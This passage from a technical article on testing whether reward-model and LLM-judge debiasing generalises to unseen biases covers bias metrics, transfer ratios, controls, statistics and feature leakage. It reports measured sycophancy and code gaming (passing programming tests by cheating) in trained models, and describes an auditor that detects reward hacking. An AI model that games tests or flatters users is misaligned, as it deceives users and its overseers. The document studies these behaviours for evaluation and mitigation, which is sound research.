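The middle option resembles a design in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which reserves one environment only for choosing settings. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results can be unstable because they depend heavily on the domain left out for validation. Rotating through all four families reduces that dependence.

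Rotation takes the most compute, but it may not choose the best settings. In the image experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with settings chosen on new examples from the training domains, and 63.8% with settings chosen by leaving out domains. Most of the difference came from the coloured digits, where leaving out one of two training domains halves the data. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Five bias families are enough to avoid the worst of this problem, but settings chosen by training on three families may still work poorly when training on four. The argument for rotation is that it chooses settings by how well the method handles a bias it hasn't met, which is what developers want to know.

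### Measuring the bias

Zhou and colleagues introduced the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong once a bias is injected:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}\to\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{correct}}}.$$

If a judge gets 200 pairs right and then gets 60 of them wrong once the worse answers are padded, its BSR for length is 30%. Counting only pairs the judge first got right keeps out most errors that the padding didn't cause.

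BSR doesn't count judgments that change from wrong to correct. One recent Skywork reward model had a BSR of 11.4% over nine bias types, with 288 judgments going from correct to wrong. But 243 others went from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Any rewriting changes a text slightly, which will change a model's judgments of some close pairs for reasons unrelated to the bias. Developers can estimate the background rate of these changes by rewriting the same pairs without adding the feature.

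The BSR denominator can also change, because a debiased judge may get a different set of pairs right before injection. The simplest fix is to compare the original and debiased judges on the pairs that both got right before injection.

Chua and colleagues use another measure for models that answer multiple-choice questions after writing out their reasoning. The prompt hints at a particular wrong answer $w$, and the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the resulting increase in how often the model picks it:

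$$\text{BRR} = P(w \mid \text{prompt with hint}) - P(w \mid \text{prompt without hint}).$$

The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer 15% of the time without a hint and 40% of the time with one, so its BRR is 25 points. If training lowers the rate with a hint to 20% and leaves the other at 15%, the BRR falls to 5 points and the ratio is 0.2.

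Unlike BSR, this measure subtracts the mistakes a model would have made anyway. It doesn't count cases in which the hint confuses the model into choosing some other wrong answer. The ratio is also unreliable when the original bias is small, since a fall from 2 points to 1 gives the same ratio as a fall from 50 to 25. For the same reason, the averaging method matters. Chua and colleagues divide the average BRR after training by the average before, which gives 0.63 for their eight held-out biases. Averaging the eight separate ratios gives 0.60, because each bias then has equal weight, whatever its original size.

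Another approach is to compare accuracy on pairs where the bias favours the right answer with accuracy on pairs where it opposes the right answer. For length bias, Shinoda and colleagues found that the reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of the RewardBench pairs in which the better response is longer and 77.9% of those in which it is shorter. The gap of 17.2 points suggests that the model favours longer responses, and a negative gap would suggest that it penalises them.

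Unless the researchers use counterfactual pairs, the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder. Some groups are also very small. In the same test, every model scored either 66.67% or 100% on pairs whose better response had less bold type, which suggests that the group had only three pairs.

### When less bias means too much correction

A method can lower BSR by training a model to penalize the feature, and a one-directional benchmark such as JudgeBiasBench will score that as a success.

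Shinoda and colleagues' results for an older method show how far this can go. The method estimates how a model's reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. They tested it on RM-Bench, which has an "easy" part, where the better response is also the more stylish one, and a "hard" part, where the better response is plainer:

| FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
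| After correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The reward model had gone from a strong preference for stylish responses to a substantial preference for plain ones. A reader who saw only the score on the hard part would think the method had been a great success, and one who saw only the overall score would think nothing had changed.

The results of Zhou and colleagues show signs of the same problem. An ordinary scalar model judged 77.0% of unaltered pairs correctly and 56.9% after bias injection, while their debiased version scored 75.5% and 80.5%. An unbiased model should do about equally well on both, so a 5-point improvement when the worse answer gains an attractive feature suggests that the debiased model penalises such features. It could have learned this from its training data. For most bias types, GPT-4o wrote extra rejected responses that contained errors and displayed the feature prominently,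 so the feature became a sign of a bad answer. Part of the improvement may instead come from the benchmark's filter, which kept only pairs that another model judged correctly after injection.

Chua and colleagues tried to prevent this in training by having the hints point to a randomly chosen answer. The hint is sometimes correct, so a model gains nothing by always rejecting it. But the hints in their tests only point to wrong answers, so the tests wouldn't show whether a model had learned to reject correct hints too often.

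In VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures, answers that are common in training are rare in the test. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that many methods did well by exploiting this reversal, for example by answering "no" where the usual training answer was "yes". Even random guesses drawn from the reversed frequencies beat the best published methods on some types of question. Methods could exploit a one-directional bias test in the same way if its direction is known, which is another reason to include mirror-image pairs and report the two accuracies separately.

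### Held-out gain and transfer ratio

If a method only slightly reduces bias on a withheld family, it may not generalize to new biases, or the bias may be hard for any method to remove. To tell which, developers need to know how much the same method reduces the bias when the family isn't withheld.

Let $B_0$ be the bias at baseline, $B_{\text{out}}$ the bias after development without the family, and $B_{\text{in}}$ the bias after development with it. Then

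$$\text{held-out gain} = B_0 - B_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{in-family gain} = B_0 - B_{\text{in}},$$

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{B_0 - B_{\text{out}}}{B_0 - B_{\text{in}}}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge's BSR for length is 30 at baseline, 10 when development includes length, and 24 when it doesn't. The held-out gain is 6 points and the in-family gain is 20, so the transfer ratio is 0.30. The method achieves 30% of its usual effect on length bias when length is withheld from development. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means the withheld bias grew.

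A method can have a high ratio and still remove little bias. Suppose another method brings the BSR down to 25 with length included and 26 without. Its ratio is 0.80, but it removes only 4 points of an unfamiliar bias, compared with 6 for the first method. When the in-family gain is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value and isn't worth calculating. Developers should always report both gains alongside the ratio.

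The in-family figure requires extra runs. Developers can keep each fold's chosen settings and train again with all five families, which takes at most five more runs, or 70 in total, and shows what the missing data would have added. They can instead choose the settings afresh with all five families available, by training on every set of four with all six settings and then once on all five. Five of those 31 runs already exist, so the total comes to 91. This is closer to how they would build a model for use, but they should do it only after finishing the folds, because it tests many versions on each family.

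The two versions should also train on the same amount of data. If each family supplies 1,000 pairs, a model trained on five families gets 25% more bias data than a model trained on four, and some of its advantage may come from that.

### Controls

Further training can reduce a bias even if the training data contains nothing about bias. Zhou and colleagues started with a generative judge whose overall BSR was 26.9. The full training procedure lowered it to 10.8, and the same procedure without the bias data lowered it to 20.7. Ordinary training therefore accounted for 6.2 points of the 16.1-point drop.

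This control matters more for a withheld family, where gains tend to be smaller. In the invented example, BSR for length fell from 30 to 24 without length data. If the same training with no bias data lowers it to 25, training on the other biases accounts for only 1 point of that 6-point drop. Measured from the control, the in-family gain is 15 points and the transfer ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.07.

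A good control differs from the method only in the part being tested. Chua and colleagues trained their control on the model's own answers to prompts without hints. They matched the method's total number of tokens, its mix of answers with and without written reasoning, and its amount of general instruction data.

Developers also need to check clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on pairs with no injected bias, because a model can become insensitive to a feature by becoming a worse judge. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, accuracy on prompts without hints was 62.9% for the original model, 61.5% for the debiased one and 61.1% for the control, so the small loss seems to come from further training in general rather than from debiasing. A side effect did appear on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, perhaps because the model had learned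 to discount what the user wrote.

Too much bias data can also do harm. When Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of bias pairs to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 4:4, their generative judge's BSR went from 10.8 to 11.9, while its accuracy on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. A team that tuned the mix on BSR alone might have missed this drop.

The clean and biased tests must use the same trained model. Teney and colleagues found that researchers often tested their methods on VQA-CP, then retrained the models on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary accuracy. The retrained models were less likely to learn to reverse the usual answers, so the second test did not measure how much ordinary accuracy the first model had lost.

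### The worst fold

Researchers in domain generalisation usually average results over domains, but an average can hide a failure. Suppose the held-out gains for five families are 12, 9, 7, 6 and −4 points. The mean is 6 points, even though the method has made one bias worse. This matters to a developer worried about an undiscovered bias, which may resemble the one that grew.

Reports should therefore give the worst fold's result beside the mean, and preferably all five results. The worst result needs its own margin of error, because the lowest of five noisy scores tends to be too low, just as the best score among six settings tends to be too high.

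The mean should also give each family equal weight. Zhou and colleagues weight their overall BSR by the number of test pairs, so position, with 500 pairs, counts 1.7 times as much as length, with 291. That is reasonable for summarising a benchmark, but in a rotation a family's weight shouldn't depend on how many of its pairs passed a filter.

### Uncertainty within a fold

Every BSR comes from a limited number of pairs. Zhou and colleagues report a Wilson interval, which remains accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ originally correct judgments, the 95% interval is

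$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 200 originally correct judgments, an observed BSR of 30% has an interval from 24% to 37%, and one of 24% has an interval from 19% to 30%. Because both models judged the same pairs, the overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the method worked.

McNemar's test makes use of that pairing by counting only the pairs on which two sets of judgments differ. If $b$ pairs change in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

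$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

which has one degree of freedom. Suppose the baseline gets 60 of the 200 pairs wrong after injection and the debiased model gets 48 wrong. If 14 pairs improved and 2 got worse, the p-value is 0.006, which is strong evidence of an effect. If 25 improved and 13 got worse, the net change is the same but the p-value is 0.07. In that case, the held-out gain of 6 points has a 95% interval from about 0 to 12. Even if the in-family gain were exactly 20, the transfer ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

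Zhou and colleagues use the test to compare judgments before and after injection. The Skywork model had 288 changes in one direction and 243 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.056. But that p-value combines nine bias types, and the model's BSR ranged from 3.6% for authority to 21.1% for race. A combined test can miss a real bias in one family, so each family needs its own test.

None of this accounts for randomness in training. The same data can produce a somewhat different model each time, so Chua and colleagues averaged their results over eight fine-tuning runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Repeating the 65-run design three times would take 195 runs.

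### Uncertainty across folds

More test pairs and repeated training runs make each fold more precise, but there are still only five families. If all five show a gain, a sign test asks how likely such agreement would be if gains and losses were equally probable. The two-sided p-value is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

Even a perfect record therefore misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. Six gains out of six would give 0.031.

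The sign test also assumes that the folds are independent, which they are not. Any two of the five folds share three of their four development families, so a peculiarity of the sycophancy data, for example, could affect four folds at once. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet) proves that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of an ordinary cross-validation average for every distribution of data. In the paper's simulations, ignoring the dependence between test errors could produce an error about as large as the variance itself. Splitting the same data again doesn't solve the problem.

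Their proof concerns random splits of examples from one source. Bias families are a harder case because nobody drew them at random. Treating the five invented gains of 12, 9, 7, 6 and −4 as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the mean from −1.5 to 13.5 points. That interval includes zero, and it relies on an assumption that is probably false. Developers can make firm statements about each family they tested, but as evidence about the next bias, five results are closer to case studies than to a statistical sample.

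### Why raw scores should stay in their own fold

Each fold produces a different reward model, and their scores don't share a scale. Bradley-Terry training depends only on differences between scores, so one model may give most responses scores around 8 while another gives similar responses scores around 1. The size of the differences also varies. Among the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the average gap between the better and worse response in unaltered pairs ranged from 1.44 to 9.15.

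Suppose the model from the length fold scores a good response 8 and a bad one 7, and the model from the formatting fold scores a good response 1 and a bad one 0. If a developer pools the four scores, the bad response with 7 ranks above the good response with 1. The AUROC, a common summary of such a ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen good response outscores a randomly chosen bad one. Here it is 0.75, although each model ranked its own pair correctly.

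Pooling can also make a useless model look perfect. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed this with random labels of 0 and 1. Removing a 1 slightly lowers the average of the remaining labels, and removing a 0 raises it. A dummy model that predicts the negative of that average therefore gives every held-out 1 a higher score than every held-out 0. Its pooled AUROC is 1, even though it never uses the example it is scoring. Ordinary logistic regression tends to predict values near the training average, so it tended to score held-out 1s below held-out 0s. Its AUROC averaged 0.23, when a fair test would have given 0.5.

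Pooling scores across folds also affects the choice of settings. Austin and colleagues found that pooled scores favoured weaker regularisation (less restraint on how closely a model fits its training data), and that nested cross-validation did not remove the distortion. The inner loop of a bias rotation should therefore follow the same rule as the outer loop. It should compare the two responses in each pair using one model, calculate BSR or accuracy for that fold, and only then average across folds.

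## How correlated families leak across folds

A method can still learn about length after developers remove every length example from a fold. Lists make answers longer, so a method that learns to discount lists may also learn to discount long answers. This overlap causes family leakage even when developers follow all the rules for building a fold. The leakage usually makes a method look better at handling unfamiliar biases than it is, but it can also make the method look worse.

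Transfer through overlap can be a real benefit. If lists and length usually occur together, correcting a bias toward one will also reduce how often the scorer picks responses with the other. But it is a mistake to expect the same benefit for the next undiscovered bias, which may not overlap with anything in the development data. Developers therefore need to know how much of a held-out gain depends on overlap.

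### Where the overlap comes from

Some features occur together. A numbered list often takes more words than a sentence, and an opening compliment makes an answer longer. The link is partly mechanical because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, the length of a response limits how many exclamation marks, bullet points or headings it can contain.

Families can also overlap because one language model wrote both the training and test texts. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems and then rewrite its correct solutions to be much more verbose, so that they could find the direction for length in a reward model's activations. The average solution grew from 171 words to 477. The resulting direction captures length, but it may also capture other features of how Llama expands a text. The risk is greater if one model writes the biased responses for every family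 and those responses should always be marked down. A method could then learn to mark down that model's rewrites, which would help on every family, including the held-out one.

Fixed templates carry a similar risk. For hedging, Fein and colleagues contrast "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The hedged version is seven words longer, so a direction computed from these pairs probably contains some information about length.

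The original preference data can also link families. Suppose most of the chosen responses came from one chatbot, which writes long answers with headings and a friendly opening. A reward model can learn to reward that chatbot's style, and a method that weakens this preference will reduce several biases even if it targets only one. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the models that produced their training data, and note that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in widely used public datasets.

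These links vary between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which a rule favouring neutrality over information agreed with 58.0% of the relevant human labels in one preference dataset and 40.8% in another. Leakage measured on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to leakage on another.

Finally, the starting model may already have been trained against the withheld bias, as several recent reward models have been for length. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, an older model was 34 points more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was verbose, but four newer models were 7.5 to 25 points less likely to. A length fold that starts from one of the newer models tests how a method affects an earlier correction, which may have been excessive.

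*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, describes a similar pattern in a Skywork model. The model penalised longer, more confident and more sycophantic answers, plausibly because of its training recipe. Each test used only two or three pairs, so the result is just an illustration.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by their length $L$ and their use of lists $B$:

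$$r = 0.5L + 0.3B.$$

Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A developer who measures list bias as the covariance between lists and the reward gets

$$\text{Cov}(r, B) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.6.$$

The developer withholds lists, trains the method on length, and removes the length term completely. The new reward is $0.3B$. The coefficient on lists is still 0.3, so adding a list without changing the length raises the score by as much as before, even though the reward's covariance with lists has halved to 0.3.

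The transfer ratio is also misleading. If development had included lists, the method could have removed both terms, for an in-family gain of 0.6. The held-out gain is 0.3, so the ratio is 0.5 even though the method learned nothing about lists.

The same problem can affect counterfactual pairs. Suppose a rewriter adds one unit of lists and lets the answer grow by 0.6 units of length. The score rises by 0.6 before the correction and by 0.3 after it. If the rewriter keeps the length constant, the score rises by 0.3 both before and after the correction, which correctly shows that the correction had no effect on the preference for lists.

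More generally, if $a$ is the coefficient on length, $b$ the coefficient on lists and $\rho$ their correlation, removing the length term changes the covariance with lists from $\rho a + b$ to $b$. Lamparth and colleagues give the same expression in an example of their own. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, the results are:

| Correlation between length and lists | Covariance before | Covariance after | Apparent effect on list bias |
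|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Halved |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Reduced by a third |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
| −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Doubled |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | Created from nothing |

With a negative correlation, the held-out result looks worse than it should, because the preference for length had been hiding the preference for lists and removing it exposes the latter. The same thing can happen with a positive correlation if the starting model penalises length. With coefficients of −0.5 on length and 0.3 on lists and a correlation of 0.6, the reward's covariance with lists is zero. Removing the length penalty raises it to 0.3, so the method appears to have created a bias toward lists when it has only removed the bias against length.

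Overcorrection can hide a bias in the same way. If training on length changes its coefficient from 0.5 to −0.5, the covariance with lists falls from 0.6 to zero. The model still favors lists, but its new bias against length cancels the effect on average.

### The single-axis identity

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define a reward's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of its best linear approximation over the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which developers evaluate the reward model. If $\Phi$ is the column of features, the reliance is

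$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi r].$$

In the worked example, the reward's covariances with length and lists are 0.68 and 0.6. Multiplying them by the inverse of the correlation matrix separates the two features and recovers the original coefficients:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.68\\ 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

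The simplest correction subtracts the part of the reward that depends on feature $i$:

$$M_i(r) = r - g_i\phi_i.$$

Their Lemma 3.6, the single-axis identity, shows that subtracting $g_i\phi_i$ from the reward sets the reliance on feature $i$ to zero and leaves the reliance on every other feature unchanged. The subtraction reduces $\mathbb{E}[\Phi r]$ by $g_i$ times column $i$ of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$, and multiplying that column by the matrix's inverse gives 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the example, the covariances fall to 0.18 and 0.3, and the reliances become 0 and 0.3.

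A correction of this kind therefore produces exactly zero held-out gain in direct reliance for every other listed feature. Any improvement in a simple covariance comes entirely from correlation.

The lemma applies only to this linear correction, on the same distribution that developers used to estimate the reliance. Fine-tuning a reward model may change how the model treats other features, because it isn't just a subtraction. The lemma also doesn't cover the responses a language model writes after training on the corrected reward, where bias substitution can occur.

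### Length and sycophancy in eight language models

The sign of a correlation can be hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues found that sycophantic answers tended to be shorter in one large set of natural responses, even though inserting flattery into an existing answer makes it longer.

The data came from 2,000 posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models from five developers each wrote open-ended replies to these posts and, in a separate query, judged whether the poster was at fault. The models wrote 14,375 replies in total, with between 476 and 2,000 per model.

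The researchers used two measures of sycophancy. The first was whether another language model judged that the reply endorsed the poster's behaviour, which was true of 38.7% of replies. The second was whether the separate verdict cleared the poster, which happened 44.4% of the time. For each measure $S$, they fitted

$$\text{length}_{ip} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{ip} + \gamma_{m(i)} + u_p + \varepsilon_{ip},$$

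where $\gamma_{m(i)}$ adjusts for the model that wrote reply $i$ and $u_p$ for the post it answers. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in length associated with sycophancy, in characters.

Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter, with a 95% interval from 108.9 to 140.0. Without adjusting for the post, the difference was 73.3 characters, which suggests that posts attracting more endorsements also tend to attract longer replies. The separate verdict had no clear association with length (an estimated 15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer).

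The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of replies, so the choice of measure matters. The endorsement label is more relevant to leakage because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured, while the verdict came from a separate query. When they included both labels in one analysis, endorsing replies were 128.7 characters shorter and replies with a lenient verdict were 16.7 characters longer.

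These are associations in one type of conversation, and they don't show that agreement causes brevity. Agreeing responses may be shorter because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. The difference is also measured in characters and isn't a correlation, so it can't go straight into the formula above. But its negative sign means that removing a preference for length could make a sycophancy bias look larger on data like these. The same correction could make the bias look smaller on rewritten pairs with added compliments, so developers have to measure the correlation in the responses they use.

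### Leakage in real reward models

An experiment by Shinoda and colleagues shows how much a length correction can affect other features. They used two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They then repeated this with a length penalty of 0.001 points per character. For each feature, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response had more of it, excluding ties. Overlap is the share of words in a response that also appear in the prompt.

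| Feature | FsfairX | FsfairX with length penalty | GRM | GRM with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 63.2 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 25.7 |
| Paragraphs | 57.4 | 46.3 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| Bold type | 67.1 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| Exclamation marks | 52.0 | 48.7 | 67.6 | 59.0 |
| Overlap with prompt | 54.6 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

The penalty contains no term for paragraphs or bold type, yet the preference for both fell sharply. If a fold had withheld formatting, this crude correction would have shown a held-out gain of 8 to 10 points on bold type. It would also have appeared to overcorrect for paragraphs, because both models' preference for them dropped below 50%. The effect did not always carry over to a trained language model. Gemma-2 used more exclamation marks after training on GRM's length-penalised choices than after training on GRM's original choices.

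Shinoda and colleagues' neuron-level method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), corrects five biases together: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold type. It selects neurons by ranking them by how their activity correlates with each feature. This can itself cause leakage, because a neuron that tracks length will often correlate with the number of paragraphs. In GRM, CIRM took 5,000 neurons from each end of the length ranking and 5,000 from each end of the paragraph ranking. A developer who withholds length by deleting its list of neurons may leave many of the same neurons on the paragraph list. It makes sense to count the shared neurons and run the fold both with and without them.

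To test CIRM, the researchers used RewardBench pairs in which the better response has less of a feature. Accuracy rose slightly for length, overlap and exclamation marks, and fell for paragraphs:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Overlap | +0.39 | +0.78 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | +1.03 |
| Paragraphs | −1.07 | −0.72 |
| Bold type | 0 | 0 |

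These changes are so small that chance could easily explain all of them. Judging by the percentages, each length gain came from one more correct pair out of about 1,210. One pair out of 97 would account for the gain on exclamation marks, and two or three out of 279 for the losses on paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the interventions for different biases may interact, and leave the question to future work. This is plausible, since removing one preference can expose another that it had been masking.

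The researchers also came close to running a full rotation. They made five versions of CIRM for FsfairX, each without the neurons for one bias, and trained a language model on the preferences that each version produced. They reported general quality and response length, so they measured the omitted bias when it was length, but not in the other four cases. The average response length was 2,345 with all five interventions and 2,368 with the uncorrected reward model. This small reduction disappeared when CIRM left out the length neurons (2,370), but also when it left out the paragraph neurons (2,370) or the bold-type neurons (2,371). An interaction between the interventions would fit this result, but differences of about 1% are weak evidence for one.

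They also give an example in which a language model trained with CIRM used fewer lists, although CIRM doesn't target lists. They present this as a sign that the method can reduce unknown biases. Lists often come with bold type and extra paragraphs, which CIRM does target, so reducing those could also have reduced the lists.

### Matching test pairs for length

The most direct remedy is to keep other features constant in the test pairs. For the formatting fold, this means writing plain and list versions with the same number of words. For the length fold, it means changing the length while keeping the number of lists and paragraphs fixed. In the worked example, the preference in a matched pair is 0.3 both before and after the length correction, so the false gain disappears.

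Matching makes the pairs harder to write. A rewriter who adds a compliment has to cut something else to keep the length the same, and the cut may remove useful content, so more pairs will fail the quality check. Some combinations are impossible, such as five bullet points in a ten-word answer. Features that are either present or absent, such as whether an answer endorses the user, are easier to match than counts. The matched pairs may also look less like ordinary responses, in which lists and length are correlated.

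In the length fold, developers should match only the test pairs, so that no length control enters development.

### Measuring partial effects

If matched pairs are too difficult to write, developers can separate the features statistically. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, they regress the difference in reward on the differences in length, lists, flattery and any other measured features. The coefficient on lists is a partial effect, the change in reward associated with lists when the other measured features stay the same. A simple covariance or correlation reflects a marginal effect, which also includes the effects of features that usually accompany lists.

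Fein and colleagues tested an AllenAI reward model whose scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with response length, which looks like a preference for long answers. Yet the same model lost 25 points in the mathematics test when the correct answer was verbose. When the researchers removed the direction for verbosity, that gap shrank to about 6 points, while the correlation on RewardBench 2 rose to 0.44. A developer who watched only the correlation would have thought the correction had made things worse. The two tests use different kinds of questions, which may account for some of the contrast, and longer answers on RewardBench 2 may also be better ones.

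Partial effects are less precise when features are strongly correlated. With two features, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.9, where reaching the same precision as with uncorrelated features would require more than five times as many pairs. The regression also assumes that effects add up linearly, and it can't adjust for unmeasured features.

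If lists make answers longer and the scorer rewards both lists and length, users will see more long answers with lists. They may care about this combined outcome, which the marginal effect describes but the partial effect leaves out. The partial effect shows whether the method changed the scorer's response to lists themselves. Reporting both effects shows how much of the held-out gain depends on length.

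### Using a second rewriting model

Developers can test whether a method has learned one model's writing habits by having a model from another language-model family write the test pairs, using new templates. If the held-out gain shrinks, the method may have relied on those habits.

The new test pairs may simply be harder, so developers should also test the version trained with the withheld family on them. Suppose the held-out gain falls from 8 points to 3 with the second writer, while the in-family gain stays near 15. The drop then probably comes from removing the shared writer. If the in-family gain instead falls to 6, the new pairs are harder for both versions, and the transfer ratio has barely changed.

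This roughly doubles the work of writing and checking the test pairs but requires no extra training. It is only a partial solution, because language models from different developers may have similar habits.

A second starting model can help in the same way. Developers can train a reward model on ordinary preference data not balanced for length, then repeat the length fold from that model. This requires another set of training runs, and the result may be less relevant to the stronger models people use.

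### Merging families or withholding two

Developers can also put strongly correlated families in the same fold. If they merge length and formatting, the development data includes no length examples when they test on lists. Any gain on lists then has to come from work on sycophancy, position and self-preference, so it is better evidence of how the method would handle an unrelated bias.

Merging two of the five families cuts the nested procedure with six settings from 65 runs to 40. But a merged fold can't show whether a method trained on length would help with lists. Holding it out also removes more data from development, and there are fewer results to compare. Even if all four folds show a gain, the two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. Length may correlate with both formatting and sycophancy, and merging all three would leave only three folds. The decision to merge should be based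 on correlations in the responses, measured before anyone sees the fold results.

Withholding a second family along with the test family shows how much the held-out gain depends on that second family. Suppose the gain on formatting is 6 points when development uses the other four families. It falls to 2 points when length is also withheld, but only to 5 when position is withheld instead. Some loss is likely with less training data, but here the gain depends mainly on the length data.

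The nested procedure's inner runs leave out every pair of families, so they already provide most of what is needed for this comparison. Once all the folds are finished, developers can look up the relevant models with the same settings and compare their results without more training. Choosing settings separately for each pair of withheld families would take 60 more runs, and those models would train on only two families.

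This comparison shows that length data matters for formatting, but not why. The data may leak information about lists, or it may be especially good for training a model to ignore superficial features. Length-matched test pairs help distinguish these explanations. If the gain remains when both versions are the same length, overlap in length cannot explain all of it.

### A family-by-family table

A table of transfer between individual families helps show where a held-out gain comes from. To build it, developers train the method on one family at a time and test each version on all of them. For five families, this takes five training runs with fixed settings and gives 25 results.

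Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, provide a small table of this kind. They train a classifier, called an auditor, to recognise from a reward model's internal activations when a response is exploiting the reward. During policy training, the system reduces the reward for responses that the auditor flags. They trained separate auditors on sycophancy, length and code gaming, which means passing programming tests by cheating. They then measured all three behaviours in the resulting language models:

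| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The length auditor reduced sycophancy by 30.3 points, compared with 34.0 for the sycophancy auditor, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.89. The ratio from sycophancy to length is 0.91. A rotation that withheld one of these families and trained on the other would therefore make this method look almost as good on an unfamiliar bias as on a familiar one. The ratios for transfer to code gaming are much lower, at 0.31 from sycophancy and 0.23 from length, and are probably a better guide to how the method would handle a bias unlike those in its training.

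The code-gaming auditor still achieved about half of the in-family reduction in both sycophancy and length. Some of the transfer may therefore come from a general effect of auditing, such as keeping the language model closer to its original behaviour. A control auditor trained on unrelated labels would help measure this general effect.

Each row covers one family alone, so the table can't show whether two families that each transfer weakly to a third might do much better together. Comparing the table with the correlations between the same features in the training responses can also help explain the transfer. If transfer is high only where the correlation is high, overlap is the likely explanation. Strong transfer between two families with little correlation, separate rewriting models and no shared templates would be much better evidence that a method generalises.

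## What withheld biases have shown for judges and reasoning models

In 2024, Chua and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, using bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to make GPT-3.5 resist one sycophantic cue. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on that cue and by 37% on the eight withheld biases. Researchers have since tried newer models and other methods, but they still train on one or a few biases and test on the rest, without rotating which ones they withhold.

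### One sycophantic cue and eight withheld biases

BCT teaches a model to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its written reasoning and answer. They then add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and fine-tune the model to give the saved response. They don't need to know the right answer, because the target is the model's own saved response.

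The training set had 10,000 pairs, with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion placed at different points in the prompt. The test questions came from other datasets, so the questions were new as well as the biases. The table gives the biased reasoning rate, except for "Are you sure?" and position, where it gives how often the model changed its answer. The control is GPT-3.5 trained on its own responses to prompts without cues.

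| Bias | What the prompt contains | Original (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | A user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | A user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer already appears as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | An earlier example answers the same question wrongly | 36 | 28 | 10 |
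| Wrong argument | Reasoning in favour of a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Squares | A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
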